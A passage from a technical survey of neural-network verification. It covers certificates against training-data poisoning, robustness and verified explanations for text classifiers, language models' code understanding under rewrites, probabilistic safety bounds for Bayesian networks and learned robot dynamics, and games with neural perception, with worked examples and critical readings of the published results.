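Ordinary certificates also take the trained weights as given. If someone has poisoned the training data, a certificate may correctly prove that the network consistently gives the wrong output. *FullCert* (2024), by the same three researchers, extends bound propagation to training. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the training step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, and the permitted changes to the data let the gradient be anything from 1 to 3. After one step, the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The next gradient depends on this range as well as on the data, so the uncertainty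 can grow with every step. If the final ranges give only one label for an input, no permitted poisoning could have changed that label.

Ranges don't capture how the weights depend on one another, as was the case for z₁ and z₂. MIBP-Cert, a later method from the same researchers, preserves more of these dependencies by describing each training step with constraints that contain products of unknown quantities. A solver must handle those constraints at every step, which makes the method hard to apply to large networks.

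## Robustness and explanations for text classifiers and language models

If a pixel becomes slightly brighter, the result is still an image and almost always shows the same thing. Certificates for image classifiers depend on this. Text has no equivalent, because a slightly altered word is usually a different word or not a word.

### Words as points in space

A text classifier first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training places the embeddings of words with similar uses close together, so a verifier can define a norm ball around an embedding as it would around an image. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) explain the problems with this approach in *The King is Naked*.

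Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, with "good" at (0.50, 0.50), "bad" at (0.53, 0.54) and "nice" at (0.56, 0.58). Under the L2 distance, "bad" is 0.05 from "good" and "nice" is 0.1 away. A ball around "good" that is large enough to contain "nice" also contains "bad", so a network that gives the whole ball one label is robust but wrong. A ball of radius 0.04 avoids this, but it contains no other word, so a certificate for it covers no actual substitution. A change in the network's answer also limits the certified radius, even if it occurs at a point that corresponds to no word.

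Antonyms often lie close together in word embeddings. GloVe, a widely used embedding, learns from which words occur near each other, and "good" and "bad" both fit into "the movie was ...".

### A safe radius for word substitution

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended the maximum safe radius from images to embedding space in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. Their method lets the user choose which words may change. It scales every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, so two d-dimensional vectors can be at most √d apart, a distance they call the diameter. If the certified radius for a word exceeds the diameter, no replacement for that word can change the label.

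The group's upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search, which it had already used for images. Each level of the tree changes one more word. At every position, the program tries 1,000 random replacements from among the nearest words and records the largest drop in the network's confidence. A filter then removes replacements that are the wrong part of speech. The lower bounds come from two existing bound-propagation tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The group adapted these tools by holding fixed the vectors of the words that were not being changed.

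The experiments used more than 20 small networks trained on four datasets: film reviews from IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and news items from AG News and NEWS. These are average results for changing one word in 100 texts per dataset, with each word represented by 50 numbers. "Keras" is an embedding trained together with the classifier.

| Dataset | Embedding | Certified radius, share of diameter | Texts with a successful replacement | Words with a successful replacement |
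|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Keras | 5.5% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| IMDB | GloVe | 1.8% | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| AG News | GloVe | 0.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| SST | GloVe | 0.7% | 81.1% | 37.4% |
| NEWS | GloVe | 0.1% | 96.5% | 34.0% |

The average upper bounds range from 65% to 99% of the diameter, but they make the networks look safer than they are because they include the full diameter for every word where the search found no successful replacement. For SST with GloVe, the average of 64.6% implies that the successful replacements were only about 5% of the diameter away. That is still more than seven times the certified radius, and a ball of the certified radius may contain no other word.

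The strongest proofs are for small embeddings. For some IMDB reviews, the certified radius exceeded the diameter, so replacing the word at the chosen position with any other word in the vocabulary could not change the label. On SST, as embeddings grew from five numbers per word to 100, the certified radius fell from 27.8% of the diameter to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. The radius also shrinks when several words can change at once. On AG News with GloVe, it fell to half its single-word value for two words and a third for three.

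The lower bounds are proved for vectors, and every successful replacement changes the network's label. It is less certain that the change is an error, because the filter checks grammar but not meaning. When "graffiti" replaced "art" in "this is art paying homage to art", the network switched from positive to negative, which looks like a mistake. Replacing "many" with "worst" in another review had the same effect, but the network may well have been right to switch.

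### Explanations that come with a proof

A safe radius shows how sensitive a prediction is to particular words. One can also ask which words are enough to settle the prediction by themselves. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, define such a set of words precisely. Let t be the text, x its embedding and M(x) the label. Each word may vary within a set of vectors around it. For a subset E of the words, B_E(t) contains every version of the text in which the words in E stay fixed and the others vary within their sets. E is a robust explanation if:

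M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t)

The whole text always satisfies this condition, so the definition also assigns a cost to each word. An optimal robust explanation is one with the lowest total cost, which is the shortest one if every word has the same cost.

The sets must be bounded because if the remaining words can become anything, as in earlier "abductive" explanations, the explanation for a text is usually the entire input. Even bounded sets can be too large. With a ball of radius 0.1 around each word, the explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review. Instead of balls, La Malfa and colleagues mostly use the smallest box that contains a word's k nearest neighbours.

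A toy classifier shows how the search works. It adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "clever, fun but slow":

| Word | Score now | Lowest score in its box | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| fun | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| but | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| slow | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The total is 5, so the label is positive. It stays positive as long as the words left free cannot together lower the total by 5 or more.

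The hitting-set algorithm collects successful attacks. Any robust explanation must contain at least one of the words that each attack changes, since otherwise the attack would still be possible. The algorithm therefore proposes the cheapest set that "hits" every attack found so far:

1. It starts with the empty set. Changing "fun" alone brings the total to −1, so the explanation must contain "fun".
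2. It proposes {fun}. Changing "clever" and "slow" gives −1, so the explanation also needs one of those two words.
3. It proposes {fun, slow}. Changing "clever" and "but" gives −1.
4. The cheapest set that hits all three attacks is {fun, clever}. With "but" and "slow" free, the total cannot fall below 1, so this set is robust.

Every proposal is the cheapest one that the known attacks allow, so the first robust proposal is optimal.

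The second algorithm, based on minimum satisfying assignments, looks for the set of words with the highest total cost that can vary together. It first frees "clever", which leaves a total of at least 1, but can't then free any other word. It goes back, fixes "clever" and tries freeing "fun", which fails. It then frees "but" and "slow" together, which works. No larger set can vary, so the fixed words, "clever" and "fun", form the explanation.

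In a real network, the worst case is not a simple sum, so every check requires a neural network verifier. La Malfa and colleagues used Marabou and Neurify on networks with at most about 20,000 parameters, representing each word by five numbers and limiting inputs to 100 words. With balls of radius 0.01, the average times were 64 seconds for hitting sets and 8 seconds for satisfying assignments. At radius 0.1, they were 59 and 42 minutes, with a spread almost as large as the averages. Attacks that change only a few words help the hitting-set algorithm most, because a small set is harder to hit. Generating these attacks in batches cut the time for the input "insanely hilarious!" from 88 seconds to 9.

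The user can also require or forbid particular words in an explanation. If every robust explanation of a film review must include the director's name, the decision depends on the name, which La Malfa and colleagues count as bias. Their proof implies that, to detect this bias, it is enough to fix all the other words and use the verifier to check whether changing the name can change the label.

### Anchors and VeriX

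Anchors is a popular heuristic method that also returns a set of words. It looks for words that, when fixed, keep the prediction the same in nearly all random variations of the text. La Malfa and colleagues checked its explanations with their verifiers:

| Network | Dataset | Average precision of Anchors | Share proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 97.5% | 7.5% |
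| Convolutional | SST | 99.5% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 97.1% | 5.4% |

Each robust explanation in the last column comes with a proof, while the percentages are measurements on a small sample. The gap is real, but it partly reflects the difference between average and worst cases, and Anchors gives no worst-case guarantee. The boxes also contain vectors that match no word, so some of these explanations may fail only on inputs that no text could produce. The method can repair a failed explanation by adding the fewest words needed for the verifier to accept it.

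Min Wu, a former member of Kwiatkowska's group, later developed VeriX at Stanford with Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett. VeriX brought verified explanations to image classifiers, including a network for taxiing aircraft. It goes through the pixels one by one, starting with those that seem to matter least. If the verifier proves that a pixel can vary along with all those already freed without changing the label, VeriX frees it too. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how the label could change. This takes one check per pixel instead of a search through sets of pixels, but it gives a weaker guarantee. No pixel can be dropped from the explanation, although another order might have produced a smaller one.

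### The case for semantic robustness

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that robustness to word substitution is the wrong goal, even apart from the problems with embedding balls. A classifier that handles every synonym in "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which no word-for-word replacement can produce. They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, turns a text into a set of new texts. A model with accuracy p on the task is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, for a small tolerance τ. The correct label can change under the rule, so "the movie was not good" should get the opposite label from "the movie was good".

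To test this, they generated film reviews from templates and trained 20 networks of each of four types on SST. All four types were about 90% accurate on ordinary reviews. They scored between 40% and 48% on simple negation and between 47% and 55% on reviews with mixed sentiment, roughly what guessing would achieve. Using bound propagation to train networks to be robust to small changes did not reliably help. Convolutional networks improved from 38% to 50% at best on negation, but fully connected networks fell from 47% to about 29% on mixed sentiment. BERT, a much larger language model pretrained on unlabelled text, scored 79% on negation and 70% on mixed sentiment, although it was no more accurate on ordinary reviews.

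These measurements support the claim that accuracy and classical robustness are poor indicators of how a model handles negation. The exact scores are less reliable. The fully connected networks scored 40% on the negation templates, but 63% on negation in a set of difficult sentences that Barnes and colleagues published in 2019. Both of the sarcastic templates printed as examples are negative reviews, so a model that labelled every review negative would get them right.

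A more basic obstacle to verifying semantic robustness is that its definition relies on an "Oracle", an ideal judge that always knows the right label and rejects any text that does not fit the task. No such program exists, and without one nobody can write down the set of all valid negations of a review, which a verifier needs. Templates provide an exact set, but it is finite and often small enough to test in full, and a perfect score on it would prove nothing about other ways of negating a sentence. The definition also uses an average, so a model could pass while always failing on one kind of negation.

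Word substitution captures meaning poorly, but the allowed substitutions can be specified exactly. With ten synonyms for each of 25 words, there are 11²⁵ possible texts, or more than 10²⁶. A verifier can cover them all at once by enclosing the synonyms' vectors in boxes. Semantic robustness is therefore the better goal for testing, but proofs still need something like a synonym list.

### Syntax in word embeddings and language models

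La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, trained "probes", small networks that use a model's internal vectors to predict grammatical facts, such as each word's part of speech or which word is the root of the sentence. They applied these probes to two older embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on six collections of English text. They then replaced a few words with synonyms, using an automatic parser to favour replacements that left the grammar unchanged, and kept the most damaging result for each sentence.

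When up to two words were replaced, accuracy at finding the root fell by 44 percentage points for GloVe and by 50 to 61 for BERT, depending on the layer. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the language models are as brittle as the older embeddings. That holds for finding the root but not for identifying parts of speech, where the probes lost about 6.5 correct words per sentence with GloVe and three to four with BERT.

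The GloVe figure also raises doubts about what the probes measure. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, so replacing two words changes only two vectors. If more than six words then get the wrong tag, most of the errors are on words whose vectors did not change, and the probe must be responsible. Some of the synonym replacements were also ungrammatical, such as one that turned "Environment Canada spokeswoman" into "surround Canada spokeswoman". The measurements are clearer evidence that the model and probe together are fragile than that the model alone is.

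### Code that looks different but does the same

Program code avoids the problem of the missing oracle, because running a program gives the right answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked language models to predict the output of short Python programs, then rewrote the programs without changing what they do. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons (x > 0 becomes 0 < x), swapped the two branches of a condition, turned "for" loops into "while" loops, and unrolled loops by writing out the last one or two rounds separately. They checked each rewritten program by running its tests, which establishes the right answer for the tested inputs but does not prove that the two programs agree on every input.

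The first version covered six models with up to eight billion parameters. A revised version from 2026 covers nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, both released in late 2025. The study measures behaviour and offers no proofs, which for models of this size would be a far harder undertaking. These are some of the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 479 programs from programming contests, as percentages of programs with a correct prediction:

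| Model | Original | Renamed | Mirrored | Branches swapped | Loop converted | Loop unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini-3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 54.7 | 44.1 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

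The low scores in the last column probably arise because only about three programs in ten had a loop that could be unrolled, and the rest counted as failures. After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether they had started at 33% or at 100%. Difficulty with unrolled code would be unlikely to affect strong and weak models so evenly. This explanation is simpler than that of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, who take the column as evidence that even the best models depend on how code is written. Counting unchanged programs as failures may also account for much of the decline in the columns for mirroring, swapping and loop conversion.

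Renaming gives clearer evidence. GPT-5.2 was right on 98.5% of the programs after renaming, so nearly all of them must have had a renamed version. Gemini-3 fell to 68.1%, and too few programs lacked a renamed version to explain that drop. In loop conversion, Gemini-3 scored at least 17 points below what was possible, since GPT-5.2 reached 72.4%. The table doesn't settle whether rewriting harms GPT-5.2's performance. The weaker models' gains from renaming probably come partly from a second chance, since each program had up to two renamed versions.

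Experts also read the models' explanations on the original programs, without knowing which model had written them. Among Llama 3.2's correct predictions, 55% were based on flawed reasoning, compared with 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3. The two strongest models may have seen LiveCodeBench in training, because it came out in 2024. Smaller models could be very sensitive to wording. SemCoder, a seven-billion-parameter model, correctly predicted the output of a function that sums a set of numbers, but got it wrong after a variable was renamed from "arr" to "eAJMfVcq".

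## Guarantees for networks with uncertain weights

All the certificates described so far are for networks with fixed weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution gives an ordinary network. Some of these networks may be safe on a given set of inputs and others not.

### From prior to posterior

Training starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting w by the probability of the training data under w, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

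p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. Suppose only two weight settings, A and B, are possible, and A makes the data nine times as probable as B does. If the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, the posterior gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. If the prior gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, the same data give each a posterior probability of 0.5.

A real network has infinitely many weight settings, and nobody can compute its posterior exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates the posterior with sampled weight settings. It makes no assumption about the posterior's shape, but it is hard to apply to large networks. Variational inference is faster and fits a simpler distribution, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout is faster still and sets randomly chosen weights to zero.

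### A safe network and a safe average

Let T be a set of inputs, such as a norm ball around an image, and S a set of acceptable outputs. The probabilistic safety of a Bayesian network is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole of T:

P_safe(T, S) = Pr_w ( f_w(x) ∈ S for every x in T )

A system can also average all the networks' outputs, weighted by the posterior, and choose the label with the highest average. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) call the safety of this choice "decision robustness".

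Neither property implies the other. For example, a task might have two labels and three equally probable networks, each of which fails in a different part of the ball. Each network gives the correct label a score of 0.1 where it fails and 0.9 elsewhere. No network is safe on the whole ball, so P_safe is 0. Yet at least two of the three classify any given image in the ball correctly, so the correct label's average score never falls below 0.63 and the averaged decision is always correct.

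Suppose that 60% of the networks give the correct label a score of 0.55 throughout the ball, and the rest give it 0.1. Then P_safe is 0.6, but the average score is 0.37, so the averaged decision is always wrong. An engineer needs P_safe when installing a single sampled network and decision robustness when installing the average.

### Sampling until the estimate is tight enough

Cardelli and colleagues estimate P_safe by verifying randomly drawn networks. Each verification can take a lot of computation, so their algorithm is designed to stop before the 292 networks that Hoeffding's formula requires. After every network, it computes a confidence interval for the unknown probability and uses it in Massart's sharper formula, which needs fewer samples when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The algorithm can stop after 171 networks if the whole interval lies below 0.1, after 181 if it lies above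 0.9, and after about a hundred if every verification has the same result.

They first tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that tells handwritten ones from sevens. The verifier, DeepGO, can handle only a few varying inputs, so they let only one small patch of each image change. The three approximations of the posterior gave similar accuracy but different robustness. With HMC and variational inference, the probability of being robust fell gradually as the permitted change grew, but with dropout it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, as it would for a single ordinary network.

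In tests on whole images, which included two kinds of traffic sign and a network with about 4.3 million weights, the group used gradient-based attacks instead of the verifier. These results therefore estimate only how often a network with sampled weights withstands a particular attack, and the true probability of robustness may be lower. The group also used this kind of sampling for a network that steers a car.

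### Adding up boxes of safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the statistical estimate with a proved lower bound. Their method searches for regions of weights in which every network is safe:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and build a box around it, letting each weight vary by a chosen amount in either direction.
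2. Push the input set and the weight box through the network together, using bound propagation. Weights and inputs now both vary, so each product of the two ranges over an interval whose ends lie at the corners of the two ranges.
3. Keep the box if all the possible outputs lie in S. Every network in the box is then safe on every input in T.
4. Repeat, make sure that the boxes do not overlap, and add up their posterior probabilities.

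The total cannot exceed P_safe, whichever boxes the program draws. An unlucky draw only makes the bound lower than it could have been.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an example with two weights. With r for ReLU, the network is

y = r(w₂ · r(w₁ · x))

The input is fixed at 1, an output is safe if it is at most 1, and both weights have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the box where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, the product lies between −1 and 1, and the output is at most 1, so the whole box is safe. Each weight falls in its range with probability 0.683, so the box holds 0.683², or 47%, of the posterior. This is a correct lower bound on P_safe, but the true value is about 95%, so the bound misses about half of the safe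 networks.

### Why the boxes strain with size

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks quickly as weights are added. A box that extends two standard deviations to each side of the mean holds 95.45% of one weight's distribution. For 1,000 independent weights, it holds 0.9545¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 parts in 10²¹. Drawing more boxes hardly helps, because the box centred on the mean holds more than any other of its size, and the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

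Wider boxes contain far more of the posterior, about 94% for 1,000 weights at four standard deviations, but they are harder to prove safe. Suppose a neuron has 512 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.001. If every weight can move by four standard deviations, interval bounds must allow the neuron's total to move by 2.05 in either direction, to cover the case where all 512 weights are off in the same direction at once. In a randomly drawn network most of these errors cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only 0.023. The box still includes the extreme combinations, so the bounds are loose, and they get looser with each layer.

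### Corrected bounds and larger boxes

In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues reported lower bounds above 0.97 on four properties of a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons. For an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, they reported bounds above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images.

Batten and colleagues found that an error in the accompanying code had inflated the published bounds. The theory itself was correct. Suppose two weights have standard normal distributions and there are two safe boxes, one with both weights between 0 and 1 and the other with both between −1 and 0. Each box has a posterior probability of 11.7%, for a total of 23.3%. The code instead merged the ranges for each weight separately, giving −1 to 1 for both, and multiplied the resulting probabilities to get 46.6%. That figure includes the two regions where the weights have opposite signs, which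 the program had never checked. With 1,000 weights, the same mistake would inflate the answer by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹.

They also introduced two ways to enlarge each safe box. Pure iterative expansion extends the box step by step until the verifier can no longer prove it safe. Gradient-guided expansion also finds which weight changes move the output away from the limit, and extends the box further in those directions. In the two-weight example, lowering a weight can never push the output above 1, so each range can run from −3 to 1. This raises the certified probability from 47% to 71%.

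The table shows their corrected results for MNIST, averaged over images. Each method could run bound propagation the same number of times. "Radius" is the largest permitted change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Hidden layers | Radius | Accuracy | Fixed boxes | Iterative expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 96% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 94% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
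| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 92% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 82% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 × 50, broader posterior | 0.01 | 96% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150, broader posterior | 0.001 | 92% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |

The improvement is large for networks with one hidden layer and small for most of the others. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, so most of the two-layer results cover changes too small for such an image to represent. For a convolutional network on CIFAR10, the gradient-guided method raised the average from 22.0% to 35.6%, but the listed radius is zero, so the images did not change.

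The first five networks in the table come from the 2020 paper, and their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001. Networks drawn from such a narrow posterior are almost identical. For another network from that paper, with one layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified probability above 99.9% or below 0.1%. A certificate for a posterior this narrow adds little to one for an ordinary network. The two broader posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.001, are a better test of the method, but their networks are smaller than the other two-layer ones.

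### Bounds on the averaged decision

Weight boxes can also bound the average prediction. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior, and every network in them gives the correct label a score of at least 0.8 throughout the input set. The remaining 10% could score as low as 0, so the average is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For an upper bound, the program assigns the remaining networks a score of 1. *BNN-DP*, by Adams, Patane and colleagues (2023), instead uses dynamic programming to pass bounds on the prediction from layer to layer.

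An upper bound on each label's average score can certify that a network is uncertain. In their 2023 paper on certification, Wicker and colleagues consider a nonsense traffic sign shown to a network that classifies two kinds of real sign. They prove that neither label's average score exceeds 0.75 for any image within 2/255 of the original. A car could treat such a sign as unknown, and no change of that size could make the network confident.

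They also divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, made up of 40 Bayesian networks, into 1.8 million cells. They report that P_safe is above 0.98 in 74% of the cells and below 0.05 in about 21%. The stated settings cannot produce these percentages, so one or the other must be wrong. They used five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from its centre, and say such networks have about 5,000 parameters. Even with only 1,000 independent weights, five such boxes would hold at most 0.002% of the posterior. The 74% should not count as evidence of safety until somebody recomputes it.

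### Certificates for learned dynamics

Kwiatkowska's and Abate's groups combined weight boxes with a classic method from control. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider a robot whose physics nobody has written down. A Bayesian network learns from data to predict the next state from the present state x and the action u:

next x = f_w(x, u) + noise

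The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe one. It is computed backward from step N, where the value V_N is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At each earlier step, the value is 1 in the goal, 0 in an unsafe region, and elsewhere the average value of the next state under the policy's action. This resembles the value iteration in PRISM, except that the states are continuous and the average is over all the network's possible weights as well as the noise.

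Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the method divides the state space into cells and finds a lower bound for each. For a given cell, it looks for weight boxes that send every state in the cell, with any noise up to a set limit, to cells whose own bound is at least some value v. It counts all other possibilities as failures, so the new bound is v times the probability of the boxes times the probability that the noise stays within its limit. If v is 0.9, the boxes hold 95% of the posterior, and the noise stays within its limit with probability 0.96, the new bound is about 0.82.

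These losses build up with each step. In the experiments, the state had four dimensions and the noise limit held with probability 0.99 in each, which gives the factor of 0.96. The bound for a ten-step path therefore cannot exceed 0.67, even if the robot is certain to reach the goal.

The same recursion can choose the policy. At each cell and step, the program tries 100 possible actions and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. Wicker and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that moves in a plane, with two dimensions for position and two for velocity. It had to get past obstacles within 50 steps. The network that predicted its motion had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They compared the certified policy with one learned from rewards in the ordinary way:

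| Obstacles | Policy | Successful simulated runs | Average lower bound | States with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| One | Certified | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Three | Learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Three | Certified | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag of five | Learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag of five | Certified | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

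On the zigzag course, the number of certifiable states more than quadrupled. The rise in the average bound from 0.189 to 0.710 is the more useful result, because a state counts as certifiable even if its bound is barely above zero. The new policy also performed better in simulation, which shows that it was not just easier to verify.

For a system with four dimensions, certification took about six hours on 90 processor cores and synthesis took about eight. The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method would need far too much computation for a robot arm with a dozen joint angles and speeds. Network depth is less of a limitation. In a separate test, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.621 with three, but drawing more weight samples raised it to 0.867 with 1.5 times the computation.

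A less obvious assumption is that the model draws new weights at every step. A real robot's physics do not change between steps, so the same weights should apply throughout a run. Suppose the data leave it unclear whether a robot drifts one centimetre to the left or to the right at each step. If the model picks a new direction each time, the drifts mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the modelled robot is typically about 10 centimetres off course. The actual robot always drifts the same way and ends up a metre off. In other cases redrawing makes the model too pessimistic, because every step brings another chance of drawing bad weights. The certified probability is therefore a lower bound for the model with redrawn weights, but not necessarily for a robot with fixed, unknown physics.

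### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a distribution on functions, without using weights. For any finite set of inputs, the outputs have a joint normal distribution. In regression with normally distributed noise, simple formulas give the mean and uncertainty of each prediction. Guaranteeing behavior over a region is harder, because the guarantee must cover infinitely many inputs at once. In 2018 Luca Cardelli, Kwiatkowska, Laurenti and Patane developed a method that bounds the probability of an adversarial change anywhere in a region, and later work extended this to classification.

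A fully connected Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, so one could certify the process instead of the network. Cardelli and colleagues point out that the result is then only approximate for any real network, and that nobody can compute the size of the error. The weight-box method avoids this error by working on the network itself.

### How much depends on the posterior

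A proved bound on P_safe applies to a particular posterior, which depends on the designer's prior and on the approximation used in training. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge this for their reach-avoid results. In their experiments on the course with one obstacle, the learned policy had an average lower bound of 0.212 when HMC trained the model and 0.399 when variational inference did. The success rates in simulation were much closer, at 79% and 83%. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, and here its estimates were five to ten times lower than HMC's. An overconfident model can thus get a better certificate, because the method does not penalise it for ignoring possibilities. Optimising the policy removed most of the difference, with bounds of 0.789 for HMC and 0.762 for variational inference.

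The choice of prior is harder to assess, since designers usually pick a normal distribution for convenience. In the collision-avoidance study, the HMC networks had higher bounds on their averaged decisions than those trained by variational inference. However, the prior variance was 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for variational inference, so the comparison does not show whether the training method or the prior was responsible. HMC also represents the posterior by a finite set of samples, so a bound that is exact for those samples can still miss dangerous weights that HMC never drew.

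The objection is weaker for a classifier that averages its networks' predictions. The posterior is part of such a classifier, so a proof that the averaged label cannot change holds even if the prior was a poor choice. But the proof must cover the average the classifier actually computes, which is usually taken over a limited number of sampled networks rather than the whole distribution.

The objection is much stronger for learned dynamics, because the posterior represents the physical world. If the training data contain no icy floors, the posterior may give almost no probability to the weights that describe them, and a robot with a certified success rate of 95% could fail every time it is on ice. Only trials on the real system can reveal such a mismatch, and they reintroduce the sampling error that the proof was meant to remove.

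## Markov models and games with neural perception and neural policies

In the reach-avoid study, a network modelled the physics of a robot's surroundings. An agent can also use a network to interpret its surroundings or choose its actions. Kwiatkowska, Parker and their colleagues have built models of both kinds of agent that a program can analyse much as PRISM analyses a finite MDP. The analysis is difficult because the networks take continuous inputs, such as positions and speeds, so the models have infinitely many states.

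### Games with neural perception

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, define games in which networks handle perception and explicit rules handle everything else. Two agents share a continuous environment. Each has a network that classifies the state of the environment and returns a percept, which is one of finitely many labels, such as a cell of a grid. Each agent also has a local state, a small memory with finitely many settings. A round of the game has four steps:

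1. Both agents choose actions at the same time.
2. Each agent's local state changes with known probabilities, which may depend on its percept.
3. The environment moves to a new state according to a fixed formula.
4. The networks classify the new state, and each agent stores its new percept.

One agent tries to maximise the total reward and the other to minimise it. A reward that arrives after k rounds is multiplied by βᵏ, where the discount factor β is less than 1.

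The preimages of the percepts divide the environment into regions, and for a ReLU network these regions are polytopes. Yan and colleagues assume that rewards are constant on each of finitely many regions and that the environment's transitions are well behaved, for example piecewise linear and invertible. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a value function is constant on each of finitely many regions, one round of value iteration produces another such function, usually with more regions. A program can therefore store the value function as a list of polytopes with one number for each.

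### A corridor with one threshold

Suppose a robot is at position x in a corridor 3 metres long, and the last metre, from x = 2, is a dock. The robot's network takes x as input and returns "dock" if x is at least 1.9 and "corridor" otherwise, so it mislabels the last 0.1 metres before the dock. When the network returns "dock", the robot gets a reward of 90 and the game ends. Until then, the robot picks one of two lanes in each round while an opponent blocks one. If the robot picks the free lane, it advances one metre. Otherwise it stays put. The discount factor is 0.8.

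Both players do best to toss a coin, so the robot advances half the time. In the corridor, its value is:

V(x) = 0.8 · (½V(x) + ½V(x + 1)) = 0.4V(x) + 0.4V(x + 1)

At first the only boundary is the network's threshold, 1.9. An advance takes the robot across it from any position at or above 0.9, so the preimage of the boundary under this move is a second boundary at 0.9. Repeating the step gives −0.1, which is outside the corridor. Three regions are therefore enough:

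| Round | 0 ≤ x < 0.9 | 0.9 ≤ x < 1.9 | 1.9 ≤ x ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 90 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 50.4 | 90 |
| 4 | 25.92 | 56.16 | 90 |
| Limit | 40 | 60 | 90 |

Each number is exact for every position in its region. Shorter moves produce more regions, and there would be 191 if the robot moved one centimetre at a time.

The model rewards the robot when it perceives the dock, even if it has not reached it. From x = 0.95, the robot can advance to 1.95 and collect a reward of 90 while still five centimetres short of the dock. A designer can instead base the reward on the robot's true position, which adds a boundary at x = 2.

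### The parking game

Yan and colleagues analyse an example in which two cars move around a square of side 4 with two parking spots. The first car tries to park, and the second tries to crash into it. Parking and crashing both depend on percepts, so the cars crash when the perception function puts them in the same cell. Yan and colleagues describe a network with ten hidden neurons that assigns each position to one of 16 cells, but they replaced it with a regular grid in the experiment.

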